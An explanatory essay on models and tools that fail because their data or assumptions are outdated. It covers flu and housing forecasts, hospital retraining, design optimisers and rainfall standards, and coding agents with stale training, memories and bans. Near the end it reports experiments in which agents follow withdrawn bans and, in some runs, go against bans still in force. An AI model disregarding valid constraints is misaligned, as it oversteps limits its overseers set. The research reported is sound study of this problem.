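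Some of the evidence supports CSET's view that Google's own changes contributed. Google reported in June 2011 that its search page now suggested related searches, and in February 2012 that it returned possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms such as fever. Both changes could alter what people searched for even if their health was the same. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell closely with the model's errors. That fits a concept shift, though outsiders could not test the explanation directly.

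Other evidence suggests the model was weak from the start. Google had tested 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points and kept the best matches. With so many terms, some will match by chance. The developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu. When a new flu strain spread outside the winter season in 2009, the original model missed it completely. A model that partly detects winter fails when flu spreads at another time of year, even if its data are recent.

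Google also did not correct the model with easily available figures. A simple projection from the CDC's reports, which arrive about two weeks late, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.23. Google revised the model in October 2013, but the same researchers titled their study of the following season *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*.

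Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell, and used a pricing model to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought many of them for more than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. Prices had been rising very fast and then slowed. In a concept shift like this, the same house is worth less than the old pattern implies, so a model fitted to the boom would have set its offers too high.

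But the company had also increased its purchases, from 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 to 9,680 in the third. In October it stopped making new offers, blaming a backlog of renovations. Such delays are costly for a business that has to resell quickly. Even with an up-to-date pricing model that is right on average, a buyer will overpay for the homes it actually gets, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Zillow's accounts show the size of the loss but not how much of it came from each cause, so the case is much weaker evidence of ageing than the hospital records, even though it is far better known.

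### What retraining repairs

The obvious remedy for old data is to retrain often on new data, and results from the children's hospital in Perth are strong evidence that this can work. With weekly retraining, the average error in the bed forecast fell from 2.5 beds in 2019 to 1.8 in 2024, while the error of the model that was never retrained rose to 10.6. Over the five years, the error averaged 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Each retraining took about five minutes on four high-end processors.

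Retraining can deal with all three kinds of shift in the data. After a covariate shift, the new records contain more of the inputs that used to be rare. After a label shift, they contain the new frequencies of each outcome, and developers may not need to retrain the whole model. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which used a Polish registry of intensive care from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes "level drift", where all the risks move up or down together, from "structural drift", where the weight of each factor changes. Re-estimating one baseline number corrects level drift, but structural drift requires a new fit. Over the decade, the links between many single factors and death changed, but these changes partly cancelled out, so the model as a whole showed only level drift.

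Concept shift is harder to correct because the model has to be retrained on new correct answers, which come late in many fields. An emergency department knows within a day whether it admitted a child. Confirmed diagnoses for Kopanitsa's diagnostic system took two to eight weeks, and lenders wait far longer to learn loan outcomes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tested a credit model on loans made from 2010 to 2018. The model's AUROC averaged 0.608 when it was trained only on loans made before 2010, and 0.661 when it was retrained every year on loans from the previous three years. A single well-timed retraining achieved about three-fifths of that gain.

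These figures probably overstate the benefit of retraining. The yearly model that scored the 2015 loans was trained on which loans from 2012 to 2014 had ended in default, but at the start of 2015 no lender could know whether a loan made the month before would be repaid. The old model was also trained on only two and a half years of early loans, so some of the gap may be due to the amount of data rather than its age.

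A model can also keep giving an outdated answer because old records outnumber new ones. Suppose the right answer for some type of case stays the same for ten years, then reverses permanently. A team retrains its model every month on all its records. If each year brings the same number of cases, and the model ignores dates and gives the most common answer, it will keep giving the old answer for another ten years. If the team trains only on the last three years of records, the model will switch after eighteen months. A shorter window makes the switch faster but leaves fewer cases to learn from, especially of rare kinds.

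Something similar may have happened at a second hospital near Perth. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retrained an admission model on all earlier records, going back to 2016. Retraining every six months cut the average bed error from 7.4 to 4.0, and retraining every three months did no better, at 4.5. With both schedules, the error still rose over the six years to 2023. The researchers suspect that large recent changes made up too small a share of the growing set of records.

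Retraining cannot recover every loss, however often it is done. In the arithmetic example, the right answer flipped on 10% of cases. Retraining can find the change if those cases follow a pattern in the inputs, such as every road that leads to a new clinic. If the inputs don't reveal which cases flipped, the old answer is still the best guess in every case, and a retrained model will make the same mistakes. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model that is slow to adapt from later data that are harder for any model, and points out that the usual scores do not separate the two. In the fraud-detection tests of *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained models beat the original in every later period, by 6 to 10% on a measure that combines missed frauds and false alarms, but their performance kept falling too. Better inputs might help in such a case, but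 someone has to identify them.

Retraining also treats the recorded answers as correct, so it cannot fix the culvert tool while the records still reflect the town's old goal. Nor can it fix a system whose own decisions have shaped the records, as when a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

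## How design tools optimise for conditions that have passed

An AI design tool uses a model to search thousands of possible wings, floor plans or pipes for the one with the best score. Errors in its model therefore affect which design the tool chooses, whereas a hospital model scores whichever patients arrive. If the design tool's model or the brief is out of date, the search tends to favour designs that depend heavily on the old conditions.

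### From the brief to the winning design

In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) describe a tool of this kind for the early design of glider wings. People first required each wing to carry the aircraft's weight at three chosen speeds without overloading the point where it joins the body. They also limited the range of shapes, for example by setting the distance from the aircraft's centreline to the wing tip at 5 to 10 metres.

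The researchers then ran 150,000 simulations of different wings and flying conditions and trained a surrogate model on the results. A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation that a design tool uses instead of a real test or full simulation. The optimiser, the part of the tool that searches, generated 16,384 wing shapes, and the surrogate estimated how each would fly. Of these, 2,998 met every requirement. The tool compared them on drag, bending load and stability, and kept the 198 for which no other shape was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. Simpler tools combine everything into one score and return the highest-scoring design. The team picked 20 of the 198 and ran new simulations of each at the three speeds.

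Old conditions can enter at any of these steps. The brief may give the weight and speeds of an aircraft that has since changed, and a limit copied from a building code can stay in the software after the code changes. A surrogate trained on past construction costs will underestimate the cost of steel after its price has doubled. The score may also reflect old needs. Davis (2020), a critic of such tools in architecture, recalls that much research in the 1960s and 1970s rated buildings by the walking time between rooms, which was easy to calculate but not very important. The range of shapes matters too, because a search can only return designs that the software can generate.

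The final simulations of the glider wings caught only some of these problems. They showed that the surrogate agreed with the simulator, with about the same average error as in earlier tests, and that all 20 wings met the requirements at all three speeds. But the new simulations used the same aircraft weight and speeds as the search, so the wings would have passed even if those figures had been out of date.

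### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a tool compares 100 equally good designs, and the surrogate's scores contain random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score goes to the design with the largest positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's score is too high by about 12.5 points on average. This overestimate averages 7.7 points with 10 designs and 19.3 with 10,000, so a wider search raises the winning score even though the designs are no better.

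Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this the "selection tax". They prove that if the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than under a normal curve with standard deviation σ, searching N designs inflates the winner's score by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. For the 100 designs, that limit is 21.5 points. They also show that if the errors are normal, the average inflation in this example is at least about 7.4 points.

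In practice, designs differ in quality, so the winner usually deserves part of its high score. If true quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 scores is about 17.7 points above average, and half of that lead reflects true quality.

An outdated condition can have the same effect, even if the surrogate is perfectly accurate for the old conditions. For example, a building's score might be the sum of points for insulation and points for using cheap night-time electricity, which vary independently among the candidates, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the electricity company then ends its night rate, the points for night use become worthless. The best of 100 candidates loses about 8.9 points relative to the average candidate, because the search favoured buildings that did well on both. A building picked at random would lose nothing on average by the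 same measure, because it was as likely to be below average on night use as above it.

The usual accuracy measures can miss such failures. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have a nearly perfect R², the share of the variation in results that it explains, and still select the worst design. Suppose a surrogate gives hugely inflated scores to 1% of designs. A check on a randomly chosen design will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. But a search through 100 random designs has a 63% chance of including at least one with an inflated score, and will then select such a design.

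One study tested 432 trained surrogates on three tasks for which the true value of every candidate was known. The rank correlation between R² and the quality lost by trusting the surrogate's choice was as low as 0.33 in some conditions. A better test imitated the search by having the surrogate pick winners from random pools, then measuring the true value of those winners. Its results had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the surrogate's performance in use. The tasks all involved designing machine-learning models, so the exact figures may not apply to bridges or wings.

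Ma and Zhao conclude that surrogates may propose designs freely, but that people should accept a design as good only based on real evaluations. With a surrogate that had passed their test, this approach reduced the number of real evaluations by a factor of 14 in a campaign of 100 designs, counting those used for training and testing. They call trust in a surrogate "perishable" because a pass lapses if the trained model or the conditions change.

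### What conservative search can fix

In offline model-based optimisation, researchers have a fixed set of past designs with measured results, and must find a new design with the best true result without running further tests. As *ROOT* (2025) explains, a surrogate model fitted to such records often predicts erratically for designs unlike those in the data. Many searches improve a design in small steps, and *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) points out that errors build up as these searches move further from the data.

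Conservative methods make unfamiliar designs less attractive to the search. A simple version subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate. A familiar design with a score of 90, give or take 2, counts as 88, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 95, give or take 10, counts as 85, so the search prefers the familiar design. Conservative Objective Models, a method published in 2021, instead penalise optimistic predictions about unfamiliar designs. Fath Lipaei and colleagues excluded any wing that was too far from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and made the optimiser use a range for each estimate rather than a single number.

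Their results show that this works when conditions stay the same. The ranges were supposed to contain the true values of all 14 outputs 95% of the time, and they did so in 94.7% of ordinary test cases and 58 of the 60 final simulations. On test cases the researchers made systematically different from the training data, the surrogate's average error was 2.7 times as large, and the ranges contained all the true values 91.1% of the time, even after an adjustment for unfamiliar cases.

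Other remedies change what the model learns. *ROOT* describes methods that learn to work backwards from a desired result to designs that might achieve it. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues for training surrogates to rank designs correctly, because finding the best design depends more on the ranking than on an accurate value for each. It also identifies the largest source of error as the mismatch between recorded designs and near-optimal ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) likewise warns that past data may cover the best designs poorly.

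All these methods still rely on the records for evidence. Conservative search protects against gaps in old data, but it can make the data's age a bigger problem. Suppose a town's records contain no pipe wider than 1.5 metres because nobody used to need one. If storms have grown heavier and the right pipe is now 2 metres wide, a penalty on unfamiliar designs makes the search less likely to choose it.

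### How spare capacity disappears

The cheapest design that meets a requirement usually only just meets it. Suppose the old 1% flood at a site is 10 cubic metres of water a second, and the pipe catalogue offers capacities of 8, 12 and 16. An engineer choosing from the catalogue buys the 12 and gets 20% more capacity than the rule requires. A tool that can adjust the pipe's shape finds a cheaper pipe that carries 10.1, because its brief gives no value to spare capacity. If the 1% flood grows by 15%, to 11.5, only the catalogue pipe can carry it.

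Engineers can protect a margin by writing it into the brief as a requirement the design tool must meet, for example that every pipe must carry 1.2 times the design flood. The margins most at risk are the ones that came from rounding up, habit or catalogues with few sizes, and that nobody listed as requirements. They may have been useful for reasons that nobody recorded.

Extra capacity can also do harm. In Norwalk Current's *‘A Brutal Storm’* (2026), Vanessa Valadares, who runs public works in the Connecticut city of Norwalk, explains that larger pipes upstream can flood people downstream, so her staff check whether the lower pipes can handle the extra water. A tool that sizes one culvert at a time would miss this risk, however much margin it added.

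### A 1% flood over fifty years

A small yearly risk adds up over the life of a culvert. If the chance of overflow is p in every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one overflow in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A culvert sized for the 1% flood therefore has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% chance of overflowing at least once in 50 years. If heavier storms have raised the yearly chance to 2%, the 50-year chance is 63.6%. The table also shows a case where the yearly chance rises evenly over the culvert's life.

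| Yearly chance of overflow | At least one overflow in 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| Rises steadily from 1% to 2% | 53.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% throughout | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Doubling the yearly risk of overflow doubles the expected number of overflows in 50 years, from 0.5 to 1. It does not double the chance of at least one overflow, because repeat overflows in the same period count only once. If the chance of every size of flood has doubled, the town can return to a 1% yearly risk by designing for the flood that had a 0.5% yearly chance in its old records.

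A design tool that relies on outdated rainfall figures repeats the same error across a town. If each of 100 culverts has a 2% chance of overflowing in a given year rather than the intended 1%, the town can expect two overflows in an average year instead of one. When engineers sized each culvert by hand, rounding up left some with spare capacity. A tool that sizes every culvert to the exact minimum under the old figures removes that protection throughout the town.

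### Stationarity in rainfall standards

The 39.5% figure depends on the yearly chance staying at 1%. WVXU's *What is a 1,000-year storm and why does it matter?* (2026) compares each year to a die roll, with the same odds every time. Engineers call this assumption stationarity. Milly and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity Is Dead* that human-caused climate change had made it unsuitable as the default assumption for managing water.

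American rainfall standards still mostly rely on stationarity, the assumption that rainfall statistics don't change over time. According to NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026), the published volumes of Atlas 14 date from 2004 to 2024, and the figures for Indiana and Ohio are from 2004. Even the newest volume, which covers Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, is based on that assumption. In 2020, according to the Water Environment Federation's *A look at the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration*, engineers in those three states, as well as in Washington and Oregon, were still using estimates from 1961. Washington and Oregon still had no Atlas 14 volume in May 2026.

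These figures affect what people build because, as NOAA notes, many engineering standards and floodplain regulations refer to Atlas 14. A design tool that follows such a standard uses the atlas figure as a fixed requirement. But many projects have a service life of 50 to 100 years, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Committee on Adaptation to a Changing Climate Online Community* (2024).

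Atlas 15, which does not assume stationarity, is due to replace these figures, with one volume for present rainfall and another for future rainfall. NOAA had planned to release preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states at the beginning of 2026, but as of May it expected to release them by September. The Trump administration had paused contracts for the work for about a month in 2025, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. *NOAA Atlas 15 Overview* (Smith, 2025) reports differences of up to 20% from Atlas 14, with increases in some places and decreases in others.

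Old records also contain mistakes unrelated to climate. During Hurricane Floyd in 1999, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, wrote down 11.10 inches of rain, but the archive recorded it as 1.10. NOAA gave this as an example of the errors it began correcting in early 2026. A design tool would have treated the wrong figure like any other.

News reports of repeated "1,000-year storms" are weaker evidence of outdated standards than they seem. A 1,000-year storm of a given duration has a 0.1% chance of hitting any one place each year, so among 1,000 places with independent weather, one would be expected every year even in a stable climate. WVXU reports that these storms come in 19 categories, with durations from five minutes to 60 days, so a place's yearly chance of having at least one is higher than 0.1%. Long-term trends are stronger evidence. According to the National Climate Assessment,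 which Sommer cites, the most extreme storms in the Great Lakes region now drop 45% more rain than they did in the 1950s.

A flood does not prove that the design figures were wrong, either. When more than 15 inches of rain fell on parts of Palm Beach Gardens, Florida, in November 2026, the city used Atlas 14 to rate the storm as close to a 1-in-200-year event. WPTV's *More than 15 inches of rain reported* also reports officials as saying that the drainage system was performing as designed. They may be right, since a system built for a 1-in-100-year storm can flood in a bigger one. But Atlas 14's figures for Florida date from 2013, so the rating cannot show how rare such a storm is now.

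### Evidence from other kinds of design

Drainage is the best-documented example of new structures being designed on old assumptions. KIOS's *An unexpected item is blocking cities' climate change prep* (2022) reported that many American cities were still building for the climate of the past, and that some states' rainfall reports were 50 years old. Before Hurricane Harvey in 2017, planners in Houston had begun to realise that much weaker storms were becoming dangerous because the infrastructure was not built for them. Outdated data and standards caused this problem, not AI. An AI tool that used the same rainfall tables would have the same problem, but the case does not show how often that happens.

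There is little evidence about AI design tools. Ma and Zhao describe a materials campaign in which a model screened millions of possible crystals for stability. An automated laboratory guided by the rankings then reportedly made dozens of new compounds in weeks. Researchers who re-examined the evidence concluded that most of the compounds claimed as successes were misidentified or already known. The case shows the risk of trusting a model's top picks, but changed conditions did not cause the problem.

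The evidence about buildings is mostly argument. Davis examined generative design, in which a designer sets goals, software produces hundreds of options and the designer picks one. He argued that a project's circumstances always change after the first draft, and that this process handles revisions badly because the designer must either rerun all of it or abandon the software and make the change by hand. An old brief could plausibly survive because changing it takes time, but Davis names no building that suffered as a result. In 2023 he added that newer tools had made his article feel dated. Christoforetti (2025), in *Resistant Data*, argues more broadly that technology tends to amplify the values a profession has inherited. She asks whether architecture's values still suit the world it designs for, but she also gives no example of a failed design.

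### Designing for more than one future

These tools can also help designers prepare for change. In robust optimisation, the tool scores each design under several possible conditions and searches for one that performs acceptably in all of them. Suppose a town compares the costs of three culverts over 50 years, and each overflow would cost $100,000. With the old rainfall, the yearly chance of overflow is 1% for the small culvert, 0.5% for the medium and 0.2% for the large. The table adds the expected cost of overflows to the price of each culvert, without discounting future costs.

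| Pipe | Price | Total cost, old rainfall | Total cost, chance of overflow doubled | Total cost, chance six times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Medium | $130,000 | $155,000 | $180,000 | $280,000 |
| Large | $200,000 | $210,000 | $220,000 | $260,000 |

A tool given only the old rainfall selects the small pipe. If the town adds a future in which the chance of overflow doubles and asks for the lowest worst-case cost, the tool selects the medium pipe. The medium pipe costs $5,000 more in total than the small one if the rainfall stays the same and saves $20,000 if the chance doubles, so on average it is the better choice if doubling is more than 20% likely. If the town also lists a sixfold increase, the worst-case rule selects the large pipe. The choice therefore depends on which futures the town lists, and a worst-case rule gives the most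 extreme one great influence even if it is very unlikely.

The glider tool used a version of this method by requiring every wing to work at all three speeds. According to Fath Lipaei and colleagues, earlier aircraft studies found that designing for several conditions reduces the loss of performance outside a single chosen condition.

Software can generate some of the scenarios. Some wing-design software groups records of actual flights to find typical operating conditions, though it cannot find a use that has not begun. Climate models can estimate rainfall heavier than any on record, as the second volume of Atlas 15 is meant to do. But people still have to decide whether to treat rainfall as something that may change, which projections to use and how much protection to pay for.

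Some governments have begun to do this. Sommer reports that since Hurricane Helene, North Carolina has started building roads for more extreme future storms, at a higher initial cost. Broward County in Florida expects storms to bring about 13 to 20% more rain by mid-century, according to WLRN's *How much rain can Florida take?* (2026), and is trying to increase the capacity of its roads, pumps and water storage to match. WLRN says the county is one of the few in the state, and possibly the only one, that has tried to estimate this. A design tool could compare pipes at both ends of that range, but other Florida counties may have no local estimate to use.

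## Why language models and agents reuse outdated methods and instructions

A design tool with old rainfall tables makes the same mistake for every pipe it sizes. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can repeat outdated facts and methods on almost any subject because it learns from an enormous amount of text. Many developers now use language models as agents, which work through a task in steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. An agent can pick up outdated material from its training or from notes and instructions that someone stored later.

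### Old training data and old notes

Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If a model's cutoff was in March and a software library (a collection of ready-made code) changes a command in June, the model was trained only on the old command.

Text from before the cutoff can be out of date too. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searched public code for functions that eight popular Python libraries had deprecated, meaning that their maintainers advise against using them and may remove them. It found 9,022 pieces of code that used the old functions and 19,103 that used the replacements. It also cites earlier research in which programmers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls. A model trained on such code learns both versions, often without any sign of which is current.

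Outdated instructions can also come from stored text. Many agents keep notes between sessions on a user's habits, lessons from earlier tasks or bans on actions that once went wrong. Companies also write instruction files for their agents. Software adds these notes and files to the prompt, the text a model receives with each request. Retraining the model does not remove an old note, because it is stored outside the model's weights.

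*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested four coding agents with old and new versions of instruction files and found that they took the required action more often with the new version, by 23 percentage points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 62% to 81%. The new files may also have been better written, so being current probably explains only part of the gain. In 57 tasks, the old file lacked a term that the agent needed, although the term appeared elsewhere in the project. Agents with the old file still encountered the term in the output of their own commands in 42 to 50% of runs.

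### When the prompt contradicts the training

Developers can address an old training cutoff by putting current information in the prompt. They often automate this with retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents and adds the relevant passages. But if those passages contradict what the model learned in training, it may still follow its training.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The probability of each possible token depends on the model's weights and the prompt, so new text in the prompt changes the probabilities but doesn't erase what the model learned in training. Suppose training makes an old command nine times as likely as its replacement, and a note about the change multiplies the odds of the replacement by 20. The odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of the replacement, so the old command still has a probability of about 31%.

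Wang and colleagues found that surrounding text has a similar effect in real models, although these do not store a habit as a single ratio. For six models, they compared the probability of a deprecated function's name with that of its replacement at the same point in a program. The deprecated name was more likely in code that had originally used it, and the replacement was more likely in up-to-date code.

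An outdated statement in the prompt can reinforce an outdated habit. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models sets of four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaced a lower-numbered one on the same subject. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when they received the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the obsolete version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model, Qwen2.5, and 87.8% for the larger, Qwen3. In every error, the model gave the obsolete answer.

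The "current" facts were invented, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The obsolete version was often true (Pierre Beaumarchais did write the play), so the old statement and the model's training both favoured the answer that the experiment counted as wrong. The experiment cannot separate these two influences, but it does show a risk in agent memories that keep old entries beside their corrections.

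### Deprecated functions in generated code

Outdated knowledge is convenient to measure in software, because researchers can run the code and see whether it works with the current library. Wang and colleagues took 28,125 real functions, cut each one off just before a call to a deprecated function or its replacement, and had seven models write the next line. Depending on the model, only 9 to 23% of the completions called one of the two, and 25 to 38% of those called the deprecated one.

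The result depended heavily on the existing code. In functions that originally used the deprecated call, the models used it in 70 to 90% of plausible completions, compared with 9 to 18% in up-to-date functions. A programmer extending an old program with one of these models could therefore expect mostly deprecated calls. About a third of the test cases came from outdated code, and a different mix would have changed the overall figure. The models included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, which are now several generations old, and they were given no information about which calls were deprecated.

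The wording of a request can also lead a model to reuse outdated methods. In *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, Lin, Liu and Bao tested five models on 667 programming questions whose original answers used one of 20 now-obsolete libraries. Although the prompt asked for up-to-date code, the models chose suitable libraries less often when the question named the old one. They did better when the prompt stated that the library was deprecated or suggested a modern alternative.

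Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested what happens when a model receives a description of the change itself. They collected 270 changes made to eight Python libraries after December 2023, later than the cutoffs of all 11 models tested. The maintainers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another in 45 cases, altered a function (for example, by changing its parameters) in 128, and added a function in 97. Each model had to write a short program using the changed function. The researchers checked whether each program used the change, even incorrectly, and then ran the programs that did.

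| What the model received | Programs that used the change | Of those, programs that ran | Programs that did both, as a share of all 2,970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the change | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| The description and full documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, plus instructions to reason first and check the code afterwards | about 95% | about 74% | 67% |

The last column comes from adding up the study's counts. The other two give equal weight to each of the three kinds of change, so multiplying them does not give exactly the figures in the last column. Full documentation made the largest difference. Most of the further gain came from self-checking, in which the model reviewed its program against the documentation and rewrote it if it found a mistake.

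Models had the most difficulty with altered functions. With full documentation, 58% of the programs that used an altered function ran, compared with 77% of those that used a replacement for a deprecated function. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what a model has learned. New names that resemble older ones also lead to errors. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the documentation for a new function called `unique_values`, it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable.

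These figures also include failures unrelated to outdated knowledge. Even with self-checking, 781 programs used the change but failed to run, and 47.9% of those failures were unrelated to the change. Many of these were ordinary syntax errors. The study also had no comparison group of unchanged functions to show how often the same models fail when their knowledge is current. All 11 models were small or older (GPT-4o mini and open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters), and none could run its program and try again.

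### Newer models and coding agents

More capable models still have trouble writing for a particular version of a library. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) gave 17 models 50 tasks in Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Each prompt named one of three versions, released in April 2023, November 2024 and March 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the oldest version, where 72% of its programs passed, and on the newest, where 85.3% passed. On the middle version, Grok 4.20 did best of the 16 models tested under the same conditions, but only 51.3% of its programs passed.

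Old knowledge alone does not explain the low pass rate on the middle version, because many of the programs were too new for it. GPT-5.4, which the researchers ran through OpenAI's Codex coding tool, passed only 25.3% of the time on that version, but 69.3% of the same programs passed on the newest one. Scoring may also explain part of the dip, because a program that ran but triggered a deprecation warning did not count as a pass.

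Agents that can read a project's current files may depend less on their training. *DoGBench* (2026) tested four coding agents on writing documentation for software users and compared their scores on changes made before and after each model's training cutoff. All four scored lower on the later changes, by 0.3 to 3.7 points on averages between about 27 and 44, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plausible range ran from a loss of 12.8 points to a gain of 5.3, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

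### Beliefs that later events have made untrue

An assistant's memory can go out of date without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. The user never mentions giving up cycling, but the assistant should not suggest it when asked to plan the week's commute.

STALE contains 400 such scenarios, which software generated and human experts reviewed and edited. In half of them, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact has a knock-on effect on another, as with the leg and the commute. The researchers placed both remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations and asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

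- A direct question tests whether the system notices that the old belief is out of date, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded question takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan because the user cycles every day. The system should reject the premise.
- A practical question mentions neither remark, such as a request for a commuting plan. The system should act on the new situation.

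| System | Notices the change | Rejects the old premise | Acts on the new situation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best ordinary model in the test, detected four-fifths of the changes when asked directly but rejected only about a fifth of the loaded questions. In all three tests, it did worse on knock-on changes than on changes to the same fact. More recent models may do better.

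Separate memory software did not reliably help. LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered more than half of those wrongly. The problem began when it stored the new remark. It found the related old entry among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

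Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to make that decision earlier. Whenever new information arrives, it searches for older entries that the information might affect and marks them as current, outdated or unresolved. The model can then base its answers only on current entries. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still acted on the new situation in only 37.5% of the practical questions.

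STALE probably gives inflated scores to systems that are quick to discard old beliefs. Every scenario contains a change, so the scores do not measure how often a system would wrongly reject a belief that was still true. It is also debatable whether some of the changes make the old belief false. A person can rent an apartment in Portland and keep a home in Seattle, and a bicycle needs maintenance even while its owner has a broken leg. In such cases, asking the user would be more sensible than assuming the old belief is false.

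### An inherited ban whose cause has gone

An agent can do harm by wrongly discarding a memory that contains a ban. Suppose an agent maintains a town's culvert tool and inherits a note from an earlier session that forbids importing new rainfall figures. The import program used to read inches as millimetres, so every storm appeared about 25 times too small. An engineer has since fixed the program, but nobody has removed the note. The town now asks the agent to size a culvert for the road to the hospital.

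If the agent obeys the note, it will use the old rainfall figures and may choose a pipe that is too small. Ignoring the note just because it is old is also risky, because the fault may still be there. The engineer may have repaired the program on a different computer, in which case a bad import would spoil the figures for every site in town. The ban may also have had a purpose that the note leaves out, such as keeping the figures unchanged while the county reviews the town's plans. As with Chesterton's fence, the agent should find out why the ban was made before setting it aside.

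The agent could instead look up the record of the fault, see which version of the program is installed and import the figures for one rain gauge into a copy. Suppose that obeying the ban needlessly costs the town $20,000 on average, a bad import costs $100,000 and a reliable check costs $200. If p is the probability that the fault is still there, the expected costs are:

- obeying the note: (1 − p) × $20,000
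- ignoring the note: p × $100,000
- checking first: $200

With p at 10%, obeying costs $18,000 on average, ignoring costs $10,000 and checking costs $200. Checking is cheapest whenever p is between 0.2% and 99%, so skipping the check makes sense only if the agent is almost certain. But a test import can't show whether the county still needs the figures frozen, so the agent would have to ask someone who knows.

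An agent may inherit more notes than it can check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six one-line memories about a business and let them look up the source records of only two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and the business was banned from using it again. In the main test, the ban had been withdrawn in a newer record, which a model would also see if it looked up that memory's source. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

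Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each took the main test 25 times. They followed the outdated ban in 116 of 150 runs, or 77.3%. The figure was 74.7% in a repeat with different wording and again in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. The models rarely looked up the ban's source. They followed the newer record in all 32 main-test runs where they looked it up, but in only 2 of the other 118. When Nakayashiki replaced one of their two lookups with the right one, they followed the newer record in 145 of 150 runs. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

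The experiment also gives a reason not to delete old bans automatically. In another set of runs, the ban was still in force but its wording was missing from the agent's memory, and the models went against the source record in 32 of 150.

In one version of the test, a one-sentence instruction told the models to prioritize checking memories that state a limit on an option under consideration. With it, 150 of 150 decisions followed the newer record, up from 16 without it. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory brought no clear improvement. Allowing four lookups instead of two also helped, with models checking the ban in 88.7% of runs.

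The instruction suited the experiment unusually well because the outdated ban always applied to the most tempting option. It might work less well for an agent with dozens of valid bans and one outdated ban on a minor matter. The scenarios were also invented, so the 77.3% does not measure how often agents follow outdated bans in real use.

### Changes that nobody announces

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the agent only had to find a written correction. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changes that no document mentioned. The agent repeatedly chose one of four actions in a simulated job, for example in finance or health care, where a hidden rule determined which action was best. Before each batch of decisions, it could try out cases of its own. The rule later changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering, a new one replaced it, and another reversed its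 effect.

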